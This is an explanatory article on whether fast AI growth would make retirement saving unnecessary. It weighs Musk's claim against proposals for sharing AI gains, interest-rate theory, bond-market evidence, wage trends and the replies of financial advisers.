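Taxes could raise more than small donations. Senator Elizabeth Warren called for a tax on AI in May. Sanders estimates that his separate wealth tax would raise an average of $440 billion a year. That would pay for about ten days of a $60,000 universal income. A tax on all profits would have a much larger base, especially if machines earned most of the country's income, but companies would have a strong incentive to move their profits abroad.

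AI companies and their owners are also promising to give some stock away. On 18 October, Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, announced a Public Benefit Fund holding 5 percent of its shares. ABC News' *Elon Musk vows to give a share of SpaceX stock* (2026) reports that the company might add another 2 percent each time its value rises by half. Shareholders still had to approve the fund. Anthropic said that it might make large donations to charities or payments to "specific populations", so most people would probably not receive money directly.

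Musk recommended giving the shares directly to the public. The next day, he promised that in 2027 he would give one of his SpaceX shares to "every kid in America", and wrote that this would be "the first of many". *Musk pledges 1 SpaceX share for every child in America* (Berkowitz, 2026) puts the cost at about $10.5 billion, based on 72 million people under 18 and a price of $146.03 a share. Musk did not define "kid" or say whether a child would have to be a citizen.

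A newborn's share would grow to about $2,000 by age 67 if it earned 4 percent a year after inflation. A person would need about 10,000 shares at the October price to draw $60,000 a year under the 4 percent rule. Musk could not provide that many out of his fortune. Forbes reported it at $916.8 billion, which would give each child about $12,700 if all of it were divided among children alone.

| Route | What a person would get | Status in late 2026 |
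|---|---|---|
| Universal high income | Musk has named no amount | No legislation identified |
| Sanders' AI fund | Just over $1,000 a year | Introduced in the Senate, not law |
| Voluntary stakes in AI companies | About $175 once for each $60 billion donated | Under discussion |
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | Possibly nothing directly | Announced |
| SpaceX shares | One share per child, worth about $146 | Promised for 2027 |
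| Trump accounts | $1,000 for a child born from 2025 to 2028 | Law since July 2025 |

Congress has enacted only one of these, Trump accounts, the savings scheme that Musk called unnecessary. The Congressional Research Service reports that eight large technology companies with significant AI business make up more than 40 percent of the S&P 500, so a child with a Trump account probably already owns a little of the AI industry. An adult whose 401(k) holds an ordinary stock fund probably does too, but many families have no retirement account.

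### Outside the countries that own AI companies

Musk's post did not limit its advice to Americans, but most of the proposals for sharing the gains would pay only people in America. Sanders' fund would pay people in America, and Musk has promised shares to children in America. The US Treasury would have no obvious reason to pay people in other countries.

A woman in the Philippines might work in a call centre for an American insurer. If AI takes over her calls, the insurer saves her wages, and the savings go to its customers, its shareholders and the company that supplies the AI. The US government can tax the profits of both companies. The Philippine government loses her income tax, and the country loses the dollars her work brought in, just when she needs help. The government could tax AI services sold in the Philippines, but local customers would probably bear part of the cost.

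Cheap robots would help a country only if it could pay for them. A country with copper, oil or popular beaches would still have something to sell. One that mainly exports clothing or office work might lose its customers to machines abroad, and could then struggle to afford even very cheap goods. AI could still bring large benefits there, such as good medical advice at almost no cost, but patients would still need a way to get the medicine.

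Paying every adult in the world $60,000 a year would cost about $350 trillion annually, roughly three times what the world produces. Rich countries would have to transfer far more than they ever have, and they now give less than 0.5 percent of their national income in foreign aid.

Some governments are investing in AI. The Congressional Research Service describes a £500 million British fund, launched in 2026, and Chinese state funds that have invested in AI for more than a decade. The British fund comes to about £7 per resident and is meant to support start-ups and reduce dependence on foreign AI, not to pay households. China's investments often give the state a say in company decisions, but they don't guarantee anyone an income.

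Norway is better placed than most countries without a leading AI company because it invested its oil revenue in shares around the world, including in American technology companies. Few poor countries have that kind of surplus to invest. The call centre worker would have to save money to buy a few shares herself, which she could do only if her pay and her country's rules allowed it.

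## What fast AI growth would do to the value of savings

Standard economics supports part of Musk's claim, since people who expect to be much richer in the future have less reason to save. But fast growth would raise the return on savings, which would matter most to people whose incomes had not kept up with that growth.

### Why returns would rise

A woman who earns $50,000 a year and expects her pay to rise 20 percent a year after inflation expects to earn about $310,000 in ten years. Saving $10,000 now would cost her a fifth of this year's pay, and an extra $10,000 in 2036 would make little difference to her, so she might sensibly borrow instead.

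If most people thought like her, borrowers would struggle to find lenders. Companies would also want more money than usual to build robots and data centres. Growth at Musk's pace could require the country to invest nearly twice as large a share of its output as it does now. Borrowers would have to offer higher returns to persuade enough people to save.

Economists summarise this in the Ramsey rule, which gives the real return at which an average person is content with the amount she saves:

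r = ρ + γg

Here r is the real return per year, g is the yearly growth of consumption per person, and ρ (rho) is impatience, the extra return people want for waiting. Each 1 percent rise in consumption cuts marginal utility, the benefit of another dollar, by about γ (gamma) percent.

If ρ is 1 percent and γ is 1, growth of 2 percent a year goes with a real return of 3 percent, and growth of 20 percent with a return of 21 percent. Economists are unsure about γ. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) gives a usual range equivalent to a γ of 0.5 to 5. With growth of 20 percent, that range puts the real return anywhere from 11 to 101 percent.

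| γ | Real return at 2% growth | Real return at 20% growth | $10,000 after ten years of 20% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2% | 11% | $28,400 |
| 1 | 3% | 21% | $67,300 |
| 2 | 5% | 41% | $310,600 |

At a round 20 percent, $10,000 becomes about $62,000 in ten years. At 3 percent it becomes $13,400.

For the woman in the example, $62,000 in 2036 would be a fifth of her yearly pay, the same share she gave up to save it. That return is mediocre, but it doesn't make saving pointless. If she had a brother who also earned $50,000 and saved the same amount, but whose pay never rose, he would get back more than a year's pay. If he had lost his job to automation by then, the $62,000 might be most of what he had.

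The Ramsey rule describes an average person. Anyone who expects a below-average share of the growth has more reason to save when growth is fast, because the return is high and the money will still be useful. Even if Musk is right about the machines, his conclusion depends on the gains reaching nearly everyone.

High returns also help his case by reducing how much people need to save. A person who wants $62,000 in 2036 needs to put aside about $46,000 today at a 3 percent annual return, but only about $10,000 at 20 percent. Someone confident of fast growth could therefore save much less and still reach the same target, but she would still need to save something.

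### Whether interest rates really follow growth

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish used this reasoning to ask when investors expect transformative AI. They define it as AI that either pushes world growth above 30 percent a year or causes human extinction. Either prospect should raise real interest rates, because people have less reason to save if they expect to be rich or to die. If γ is 1, growth of 30 percent would imply a real interest rate of 31 percent.

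To test the link with growth, they first looked at inflation-linked government bonds. These bonds pay a set return on top of inflation, so their yields directly measure real interest rates. The data begin in 1985 for Britain and in the 1990s for the United States, Canada and Australia. They also used professional forecasts of growth and inflation in 89 countries to estimate real rates on ordinary bonds, and subtracted an allowance for default risk.

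Chow and colleagues report that real interest rates were higher when people expected faster growth, and that high ten-year rates tended to come before decades of faster growth. Rates also responded to patent shocks, which are bursts of innovation that should raise expected growth for reasons unrelated to interest rates. This makes it more likely that expecting faster growth raises rates.

The direction of the effect is fairly convincing, but its size under an AI boom is a guess. American data on inflation-linked bonds start in 1999, so by 2022 only about four starting years could be compared with twenty years of later growth, and those periods overlap almost entirely. More importantly, no country in the data has grown by 20 or 30 percent a year over a decade.

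In an earlier forum post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish pointed out that real rates on 30- to 50-year bonds were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or investors were badly underestimating it.

Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objected that economic growth "is not really one thing". More of the same goods makes each extra dollar less useful, but new goods may not. If a clinic in 2045 sells a treatment that gives a 75-year-old ten more healthy years, she may want money more than she did at 45, even if she now owns more televisions. Chow and colleagues accept that new goods could break the link between growth and interest rates. They also accept that the link would break if people cared only about how their consumption compared with everyone else's, because growth that raised everyone's consumption equally would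 leave each person wanting money as much as before.

Both exceptions make interest rates less useful for forecasting. They also weaken Musk's claim, because in each case people become richer but still have a strong use for savings.

### How investors react to new AI models

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) studies US government bond yields around 30 release dates of major models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. If investors expected AI to make everyone rich, good news about AI should have pushed long-term interest rates up.

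The falls came mainly around releases that looked like good news about AI progress. Andrews and Farboodi identified these by checking whether forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus had brought forward their predicted date for general AI. No set of three or fewer releases explains the pattern.

Taken literally, the Ramsey rule would imply that each release made investors slightly more pessimistic. With γ at 2, the average fall is equivalent to investors expecting consumption to grow 0.049 percentage points a year more slowly. The fall could also mean that investors saw less chance of an extreme outcome, whether extinction or a world without scarcity.

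Andrews and Farboodi list several other explanations. AI might enrich people who own shares while the people who buy safe bonds expect to fall behind. Or the gains might go to wealthy households that save a lot, and their extra demand for bonds would push yields down. Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, argue that falling yields don't necessarily mean that investors expect lower growth. Faster growth would raise tax revenue, which would make government debt safer and let the government borrow more cheaply.

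*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) found that yields fell around releases of closed models, which only the developer can run, but rose around releases of open-weight models, which anyone can download. This would fit with investors expecting open models to spread the gains more widely, though other explanations are possible.

This evidence can't settle which explanation is right, but it does suggest that bond investors treat AI as important for the whole economy. Still, a shift of 0.1 points is tiny compared with the 18-point rise that the Ramsey rule predicts for 20 percent growth.

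### Real yields in late 2026

Real yields have risen a lot. The ten-year inflation-linked US government bond yielded 2.95 percent on 3 December 2026 (Lange 2026, *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation*), up from 1.843 percent at a Treasury auction a year earlier (Enna 2025, *10-year TIPS reopening auction gets real yield of 1.843% to lukewarm demand*). The thirty-year real yield rose from an average of 0.4 percent in 2020 to 3.34 percent in early October 2026 (Kotlikoff 2026, *TIPS Are Screaming -- Buy Me!*).

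Musk told The Economist that money wouldn't matter in 2036, the year the ten-year bond matures. The bond's price allows a rough estimate of how much weight investors could be giving his forecast. Suppose the bond would yield 2 percent if nobody expected an AI boom, and growth of 26 percent a year would bring a real return of 27 percent. A promise of $100 of purchasing power in 2036 would then be worth $82 today without the boom and about $9 with it. At a yield of 2.95 percent, it costs about $75, which is what investors would pay if they gave Musk's boom a 10 percent chance.

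If bond buyers saw an even chance that everyone would be rich by 2036, they would pay only about $46, and the yield would be above 8 percent. Bond prices are therefore hard to reconcile with a widespread belief that this will happen, but they are consistent with a modest chance of it.

Even 10 percent is probably too high, because AI optimism is only one possible reason for the rise in yields. Governments are also borrowing heavily. *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (Robertson, 2026) puts the US deficit at about $1.9 trillion this year, or 6 percent of GDP. In Clark Center Forum's *What is Driving Up Yields?* (2026), about 80 percent of a panel of finance professors, weighted by confidence, agreed that worsening public finances had contributed substantially to the rise.

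AI companies are borrowing too. Newsroom America's *AI Bond Boom Lifts US Treasury Yields, AMRO Analysis Finds* (2026) describes a study of 14 bond issues by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Ten-year Treasury yields rose by about 0.038 percentage points more on announcement days than on other days. If none of those rises had faded, they would add up to about half a percentage point since 2023. The theory predicts such a rise early in an AI boom, when companies have to pay more to borrow the savings they need to build things.

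Jacob Manoukian of JPMorgan Private Bank offers the most optimistic explanation for rising bond yields. He suggests that investors may be "sniffing out" better productivity from AI investment (Reuters, *Bond market may be pricing AI productivity gains as yields rise*, 2026). Chinn's *Is It Real?* (2026) found that most of the rise in ten-year yields since February was in real yields, as Manoukian's explanation requires. But heavy government borrowing can also raise real yields.

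Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, used the sharp fall in AI shares in early November to test whether hopes for AI or borrowing by AI companies had driven up long-term yields. If they had, he reasoned, yields should have fallen with the shares. Two-year and ten-year yields did fall, but the rate investors expected to earn on a ten-year bond starting ten years from now did not. Brooks blames government deficits for the rise in long-term yields. He had favoured that explanation beforehand, and the test covered only one week, but the result is some evidence against AI being the main cause.

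Robeco's *Divergent* reports a February 2026 poll in which nearly 60 percent of economists expected AI to have a negligible effect on the neutral real interest rate, the rate that neither speeds up nor slows down the economy.

Company investment suggests more optimism. The five largest American technology firms spent $380 billion on equipment and buildings in 2025, and forecasters expect them to spend about twice that in 2026. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, warn that these firms risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match this spending. The investment shows that managers expect very large profits, but the firms could earn those profits without general abundance.

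The same problem affects the bond yields. If the people who set bond prices expect AI to make shareholders rich and leave everyone else where they are, yields could stay low even if an enormous boom is coming. Low yields are therefore better evidence against abundance for everyone, which Musk's claim requires, than against fast growth.

Investors also disagree with Musk about prices. An ordinary ten-year Treasury bond yielded 5.08 percent on 3 December, about 2.1 points more than the inflation-linked one. The gap is roughly the annual inflation investors expect until 2036. If they expected the deflation he forecasts, they would buy ordinary bonds and push the gap below zero.

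### If wages shrink, savings matter more

If employers no longer need to pay people to work, more of the country's income will go to owners of property. Savings are a form of property, so they could become more valuable.

Workers have received about 60 percent of output for hundreds of years, according to *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), a conversation with the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell. The rest goes to owners of machines, land and companies. Workers' share has stayed roughly the same through the Industrial Revolution and all the automation since, which is a good reason to doubt predictions that it is about to collapse. But earlier machines still needed people to run them, so the pattern may not hold if AI can run without them.

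In the figures Jones and Tonetti use for the American economy, each dollar of capital produces about 40 cents of output a year and loses 5 cents to wear. If workers receive 60 percent of the output, the owners of capital keep 16 cents, or 11 cents after wear. If machines did all the work and workers received nothing, owners would keep all 40 cents, or 35 cents after wear. Their return before tax would triple even if the economy produced nothing extra.

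The blogger L Rudolf L argues in *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* (2024) that employers who can rent AI have less need to pay people. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can. Talented people without money would lose the usual way of getting rich, and governments and companies would have less reason to care about people who no longer produce anything they need.

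L Rudolf L later added a note saying that many readers had misunderstood "capital" to mean only money. He had also meant things like factories and data centres, and his main worry was power in society rather than anyone's retirement account. His essay is therefore weak support for keeping a large bank balance but better support for owning shares, since a stock fund in a 401(k) is a claim on factories and data centres.

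*Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) describes a possible future in which people who had little saved when AI took over most work could not support themselves afterwards. That possibility is a reason to save while still earning a wage, which is nearly the opposite of Musk's advice. Anyone who waited for returns to reach 20 percent before starting to save might lose their job first and have no wages left to save.

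### What happens to wages

Whether the labour share collapses depends on whether machines can do every task or only most of them. If a few essential tasks still need people, those people become the bottleneck, and their pay can rise a lot. A physiotherapist whose patients are ten times richer can charge more, unless a machine can do her job too.

In a 2024 model by the economist Anton Korinek and his co-author Donghyun Suh, wages depend on how quickly automation advances compared with the building of new capital. If automation is slow enough, people always have enough work, and wages may rise forever. If machines can eventually do everything people can, wages collapse. Wages can also fall before that point if automation displaces workers faster than new capital can employ them.

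Rising wages therefore don't guarantee that wages will hold up later, because workers could be better paid than ever a few years before they lose their bargaining power. Korinek and Trammell's 2020 review of growth models, which Chow and colleagues summarise, found that AI's effect on workers' share of income varies widely with the models' assumptions. Economists can use theory to work out what would make wages collapse, but not yet how likely a collapse is.

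People who expected such a collapse might start saving more now. In the model of *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), households' wealth when AI arrives determines how much of its labour they control. Households therefore compete to build up wealth beforehand, and interest rates rise because lenders want compensation for giving up a share of that control. Expecting to need savings can therefore raise real interest rates, as can expecting not to need them.

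### Inequality between savers

In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay from the end of 2025, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel follow the argument over generations. They start from the economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that inequality tends to grow unless governments redistribute or a shock such as a large war intervenes. In his account, rich people save more of their income and earn higher returns. His examples include the largest American university endowments, which could afford better managers and earned unusually high returns from 1980 to 2010.

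In an ordinary economy, this increase in inequality has a limit. When owners accumulate more machines than workers can use, the machines earn less and the workers become more valuable. Trammell and Patel think that full automation would probably remove the limit, because new machines would not need workers, and that inequality could then keep increasing.

Small differences in returns would compound into large differences in wealth. Suppose a rich family has ten times as much wealth as an ordinary one and earns 10 percent a year, while the ordinary family earns 7 percent. If both reinvest everything, after thirty years the rich family has 23 times as much as the ordinary one.

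That is discouraging for small savers, but it is not a reason to stop saving. The ordinary family's savings would have grown more than sevenfold, enough to buy a great many cheap goods.

### How owners could lose their gains

Owners would keep high returns only if the law allowed it, and the money for a universal high income would have to come largely from them. If a tax took half of a 20 percent annual return, $10,000 would grow to about $26,000 in ten years instead of $62,000. The saver would also receive the public payments, so she would need the money less, but she would still have more than someone who had saved nothing.

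Outright seizure would be worse. The French nobility is the usual historical example, because revolutionaries took much of its property by force. One contributor to *How much of their original capital did the French nobility retain*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, worries more that powerful owners might make laws and financial arrangements so complicated that other owners would lose their wealth through due process. A person with $80,000 in a pension fund would struggle to notice this, let alone resist it. But a government that still had to win elections would probably tax large fortunes before small pensions.

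Returns could also fall by themselves. Suppose a robot costs $20,000 and earns its owner $10,000 in its first year. If better manufacturing then halves the price of new robots, the old one is worth at most $10,000, and its owner has gained nothing. The falling prices that Musk expects would therefore hurt people who already owned the machines, and larger drops would hurt them more.

Competition could have a similar effect on AI companies. If several of them sell nearly the same service, most of the benefit goes to customers. The profits would move to whatever remained scarce, perhaps electricity, copper, building permits or land. A saver who correctly predicted fast AI growth could therefore still choose investments that gain little from it.

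Small savers may also be shut out of the best investments. *Let them eat Nvidia chips*, a review of an essay by Trammell and Patel, describes their argument that AI investments are increasingly in private companies, which ordinary people cannot buy. It cites the data company Databricks, which raised $4 billion from private investors in a single round. Part of this argument is weaker now, since SpaceX shares began trading in June 2026 and large technology companies already dominate the main stock index. But people who buy when a company goes public pay a price that already includes much of its expected success, and earlier investors have received most of the early growth.

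### Cash, bonds, shares and land

An AI boom would affect each type of saving very differently.

Cash does well only if prices fall, as Musk predicts they will. If the Federal Reserve kept inflation at 2 percent while the economy boomed, banknotes would slowly lose value and earn none of the high returns available elsewhere. A savings account would be safer than banknotes in that case, because banks would probably raise their interest rates as market rates rose.

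Bonds are more exposed to a sudden rise in expected growth. An inflation-linked bond that pays $10,000 in today's purchasing power in ten years costs about $7,500 at a real yield of 2.95 percent. If investors suddenly came to expect growth of 20 percent a year and demanded a real return of 21 percent, its price would drop to about $1,500. An owner who had to sell at that price would lose 80 percent, though one who held the bond to maturity would still receive the full amount. Bond funds never mature, so their owners couldn't wait for repayment in the same way, but the funds would gradually reinvest at the higher rates.

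Ordinary bonds pay a fixed number of dollars, so inflation reduces what those payments can buy and deflation increases it. Kotlikoff calculates that $100,000 put into a broad bond index at the start of 2020 was worth $78,000 in October 2026 after inflation, while the same sum in shares was worth $200,000. He thinks inflation-linked bonds are now the better choice because they protect against another burst of inflation. Someone who was sure that Musk's predicted deflation would happen would prefer ordinary bonds. Inflation-linked bonds also offer some protection against deflation, Lange explains, because the Treasury repays at least the original principal at maturity even if prices have fallen.

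Shares are harder to predict than either. Faster growth raises companies' future profits, but higher interest rates make those profits worth less today. A standard formula for the price of a share divides its yearly dividend by the difference between r and the growth rate of dividends. With γ at 1, growth of 2 percent gives a price of 100 times the dividend, or 1 / (0.03 − 0.02). Growth of 20 percent gives the same price because the two effects cancel out. With γ at 2, raising growth from 2 to 20 percent cuts the price from 33 times the dividend to less than 5 times.

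In the second case, shares would lose 86 percent of their value when the boom became obvious. An investor who already held them would then earn about 41 percent a year and need almost six years to recover the loss. For this reason, Chow and colleagues consider share prices a poor guide to expectations about AI.

Individual companies could also differ enormously from the average. A table in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) lists AI assets and the things AI needs as gaining value, and companies that AI can replace as losing it. Something similar happened in early 2026, when, according to Robeco, shares in financial services firms, property brokers, freight companies and data providers fell because investors feared that AI would disrupt them. A fund that holds the whole market owns both the winners and the losers, so its investors don't have to guess which companies will win,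 provided the winners are on the stock market.

Land in attractive places would stay scarce, so rents there would probably rise. But higher interest rates would make those future rents worth less today, just as they do with company profits. Land is also easy to tax because its owners can't move it abroad. And some land is valuable only because of the work people do nearby. If AI empties the offices in a financial district, land there may lose value even as the country gets richer.

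A house combines land and a building, and its owner could gain on one and lose on the other. Suppose a $400,000 house consists of a plot worth $160,000 and a building worth $240,000. If robots cut the cost of building by 80 percent, nobody would pay more than $48,000 for the building. The plot would have to more than double in value, to $352,000, for the owner to break even. She would still have somewhere to live without paying rent.

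## What financial advisers and retirement economists answered

Nearly all the advisers and retirement economists who answered Musk told people to keep saving. Most were responding to the January podcast, in which he called saving for retirement irrelevant, and few seem to have commented again since the October post. They usually argue that the abundance he predicts may not arrive, may arrive late or may not reach everyone. A few accept his forecast but still recommend saving, which answers his reasoning more directly.

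### Old quotations in new articles

The first answers came within ten days of the podcast. On 15 January, RNZ's *Should you take Elon Musk's advice not to save for retirement?* (2026) quoted three New Zealanders from firms that run investment funds and a fourth who founded a consumer finance site. Business Insider consulted seven experts that month, including the retirement economist Alicia Munnell and the technology writer John Nosta. The economist Allison Schrager (2026) published *Musk Is Wrong About AI and Retirement* in Bloomberg Opinion on 27 January. Ted Jenkin, a financial adviser for almost 35 years, called Musk's advice reckless in an opinion piece for Fox News.

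Olivia Mitchell, a pension economist at the Wharton School, called Musk's advice risky and potentially damaging, according to the Pension Research Council's *Why Optimism Isn’t a Retirement Strategy* (2026).

A second group spoke to Kerry Hannon for a Yahoo Finance column on 5 May. Noude (2026) reported their remarks in *Retraite : Elon Musk dit d’arrêter d’épargner*, published by a newspaper in Benin on 2 November, four days after Musk's new post. Noude credits Hannon, gives the date of her column and doesn't mention the October post, but a reader who saw only his headline could easily think the advisers were responding to it.

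IBTimes UK also cited "seven financial and technology experts" against Musk's renewed claim on 2 November. Business Insider's January panel had the same number of people and mixture of backgrounds, so IBTimes UK was probably reusing that panel. Its article is weak evidence that seven more experts had considered the October post.

The clearest new contribution is *If AI makes us richer, can you afford to save less?* (Varghese, 2026), a Gulf News column published on 29 November. Varghese is the newspaper's personal finance editor, not a financial adviser.

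| Date in 2026 | Who | Position | Main reason to keep saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 January | Dean Anderson | Founder of Kernel Wealth, a fund manager | Hoping that governments or trillionaires will share fairly is not a plan |
| 15 January | Rupert Carlyon | Founder of Koura, a retirement fund provider | Rich people have shown no wish to fund a basic income |
| 15 January | Shamubeel Eaqub | Chief economist of Simplicity, a fund manager | Creating wealth is different from distributing it |
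| 15 January | Christopher Walsh | Founder of MoneyHub, a consumer finance site | Nobody else will provide for your retirement |
| 27 January | Allison Schrager | Economist and Bloomberg Opinion columnist | Saving protects against an uncertain future |
| Early 2026 | Ted Jenkin | Financial adviser | Lost years of growth are hard to recover |
| By 10 February | Olivia Mitchell | Professor at the Wharton School | Optimistic scenarios may fail |
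| 5 May | Conor Kelly | Adviser at Prime Capital Financial | Money is unlikely to disappear soon |
| 5 May | Dan Galli | Financial planner in Massachusetts | Past visions of the future only partly came true |
| 5 May | Pam Krueger | Founder of Wealthramp, which refers people to advisers | A cheaper future would leave savers better prepared |
| 29 November | Justin Varghese | Personal finance editor at Gulf News | Nobody can yet put a figure on the savings or the new income |

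The age of the quotations matters partly because AI has continued to develop since they were given. An adviser who thought in January that Musk was decades too early might have shortened her estimate by November, and readers can't tell from her January answer whether she did.

### What the advisers have to gain

Many financial advisers charge a percentage of the money they manage, often about 1 percent a year. At 1 percent, a client with $500,000 pays $5,000 a year. If she stops adding $10,000 a year, the adviser earns $100 less in the first year and about $1,000 less a year after a decade, before counting investment growth.

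In Value Research's *How to save for Musk's utopia*, the columnist, who runs an Indian business that advises people on saving and investing, tells readers to treat his enthusiasm "with a healthy dose of suspicion".

IRA Financial, which sells retirement accounts, argues in *Why Elon Musk Is Wrong About Retirement* that people will still need money and savings after AGI arrives. Its founder, Adam Bergman, is also the specialist who gave the warning in GOBankingRates' *Elon Musk Claims AI Will End Retirement Saving*, so the two articles are not really independent. Prime Capital Financial's website has the opening of a column quoting Kelly, the firm's own adviser. Even Terzo's article about living on Social Security includes a sponsor's link to a retirement income guide among its summary points.

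Earning fees from savers' accounts doesn't make the advisers wrong. Mitchell and Schrager don't depend on those fees and reach the same conclusion. Musk also has an interest, since hopes for AI support the value of his companies.

An adviser's incentive is more likely to show in what she leaves out. If she charges by the amount she manages, she has little reason to tell a client he has saved enough. In their published remarks, the advisers hardly consider people who already save more than they will need, such as a couple with a paid-off house, two good pensions and a large investment account. The advisers are therefore more convincing when they say people should save something than when they imply nobody should save less.

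### If the forecast fails

Galli said that the futuristic promises of his childhood had only partly come true in sixty years, and that planning for nothing could end in failure. This is a reasonable warning about forecasts in general, but it has little to do with AI in particular. Musk's own record is better evidence, because his products have tended to arrive later than he said they would.

Kelly, who describes himself as a Musk fan, said it is hard to imagine money disappearing soon because people have always had some form of it, from shells and beads to gold and digital payments. But people in all those societies needed one another's labour, and Musk predicts the end of money because he expects that need to end. Kelly's argument also doesn't apply to the versions of Musk's forecast in which money survives but prices collapse or the government pays everyone.

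The labour economist Ioana Marinescu doubts the timing of Musk's prediction that work would become optional. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Predicts an 'Automated Future'* reports her view that AI software is getting cheaper while robots remain costly and specialised, and that progress in making machines often slows after a long period of development. This matters to savers because old people need physical help as well as software. She also cited an October 2025 Yale report that found AI had not clearly disrupted the wider labour market, but it can't show whether that was still true in late 2026.

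All three arguments depend on Musk's premise being false, so they would be wrong if abundance arrived on time. They are still a fair answer to the October post, in which Musk treated its arrival as certain.

Schrager argues that the purpose of saving and investing is to hedge against an uncertain future, and that nobody, including Musk, knows what AI will bring. Her argument doesn't depend on his forecast being wrong. On this view, saving is like fire insurance, which isn't pointless in the years when the house doesn't burn down. Musk would have to be almost certain of his forecast to call saving pointless in advance.

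But insurance costs money, and how much a person should buy depends on the odds. Someone who thinks abundance by 2040 is likely has reason to buy less than someone who thinks it is a fantasy. Schrager's argument supports having retirement savings, but it doesn't show that a person should keep contributing the same amount.

Several advisers argue that saving unnecessarily is a less serious mistake than saving too little. "If it turns out better than you expected, yay", Eaqub told RNZ, and if it doesn't, "you're still good". Krueger told Hannon that a future more affordable than expected would only leave the saver better prepared. Value Research calls saving money that turns out not to be needed "a bit embarrassing" and failing to save money that is needed "ruinous".

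The difference between those mistakes is real, but Value Research understates the cost of unneeded savings when it calls it "almost nothing". For a family living on $45,000 a year, saving 10 percent means setting aside $375 a month that might otherwise pay for childcare or a more reliable car. If the family would have been rich in 2040 anyway, it will have gone without those things for no benefit. The argument would also justify saving half of one's pay, because there is always some possible future bad enough to require it. It is strongest for a person's first savings and weakens as those savings grow.

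Moneywise's *Musk says saving for retirement ‘won’t matter’ in 10 or 20 years* treats his remarks as a description of a theoretical economy, and objects mainly that people might mistake them for permission to stop saving. That reading is generous to Musk, who introduced the January remark as a "side recommendation".

### Bills before abundance

Jenkin's plainest objection is that groceries, housing and healthcare "don't wait for AI". This holds even if Musk is eventually right, since Musk himself told Diamandis to expect a bumpy transition.

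HousingWire, which covers the American housing market, cites a study by the Center for Retirement Research at Boston College that found 83 percent of retirees face unexpected costs. These average about $6,000 a year over retirement, nearly a quarter of the average Social Security benefit. Only 58 percent had enough cash to cover one year of such costs. The others might have to borrow or sell something, and some would draw on their home equity.

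Most of the unexpected spending went on home repairs and health. Cheap robots and medical AI might eventually reduce both. On the podcast, Musk predicted that within five years everyone would have better medical care than anyone has now. If he is right about the date, unexpected health spending could fall by early 2031, but retirees would still have to pay for home repairs in the meantime.

The need for emergency savings is a weaker argument against Musk's October post, which didn't discuss them. The Miami Herald's *Elon Musk has a shocking message on 401(k)s and Social Security* cites a Federal Reserve survey in which 55 percent of adults had three months of expenses set aside, down from 59 percent in 2021. Fewer than half could cover an unexpected $2,000 bill from savings alone. These figures still show how few people could get through a long period without work.

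Younger people may face the difficult years while they are still of working age. Varghese imagines a household in the United Arab Emirates whose bills fall by 100 dirhams a month because of AI, while one member loses 400 dirhams in monthly pay because her employer cuts her shifts. The household benefits from some of the lower prices Musk describes but is still 300 dirhams a month worse off.

In his example, her ability to save falls before her need for savings does. He attributes this to the employer's choices. One study he cites followed 5,000 customer support agents, who resolved about 15 percent more issues an hour with an AI assistant. A company could use that gain to answer more calls or raise pay, or it could stop replacing people who leave. Varghese also cites the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who found that industrial robots reduced employment and wages in the American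 labour markets most exposed to them between 1990 and 2007.

The study shows that a technology can make goods cheaper for a whole country while leaving particular towns poorer for years. The robots it covered did a narrow range of factory work, so it can't show how large the losses from AI would be.

A 30-year-old who expects to lose her job at 38 might want more of her savings somewhere she can reach before retirement, because early withdrawals from a traditional 401(k) carry a penalty. Jenkin recommends an emergency reserve alongside retirement accounts but doesn't say how to divide money between them.

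### Who would share the gains

Anderson thinks the advice would make people's security depend on the "whim and hope" that others will redesign taxes, ownership and welfare fairly. Jenkin similarly argues that Musk's future needs technology to arrive on schedule, wealth to spread widely and governments to adapt smoothly. He thinks technological revolutions usually concentrate wealth first and reduce inequality later, if at all.

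Carlyon doubts there would be money for a basic income, because the wealthy have shown no desire to pay higher taxes for it. Their reluctance is a political obstacle, but governments usually impose taxes whether or not the people who pay them want to.

Eaqub told RNZ that "we just don't have the mechanisms to make everyone equally well off". Musk's claim requires only that everyone has enough, not that everyone is equally well off. New Zealand pays nearly all its residents over 65 a public pension, whatever they earned or saved, so it already has a way to pay old people, but it hasn't committed to paying them far more.

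Many people who work in the UAE plan to retire in another country. Varghese asks whether a universal high income would come from the country where they had worked or the one where they lived in old age, a question most American commentators have no reason to consider. A worker can't include the payment in a retirement budget without knowing which country would pay it, how much it would be and when it would start.

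These objections answer Musk's conditional claim as he worded it. His January condition covered only the technology, all of which could arrive while a retired cleaner still had no money. If "abundance" already means that everyone has plenty, they are objections to his premise instead.

### Public pensions, compounding and the employer's match

Advisers also point to the gap in Social Security's funding. The Miami Herald article gives possible cuts of 23 to 28 percent, and *Social Security faces a 24% cut in 2032* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports a watchdog's estimate of 24 percent. Both are somewhat larger than the Trustees' 22 percent. The gap is not evidence that Musk is wrong, and Congress could close it much more easily if AI had made the country several times richer.

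Jenkin warns that a 40-year-old who stops saving for ten years could easily miss out on hundreds of thousands of dollars. With a 4 percent return after inflation, someone who had been saving $10,000 a year would have about $234,000 less at 67, so he is right for a person who saves that much. At $3,000 a year, the loss would be about $70,000.

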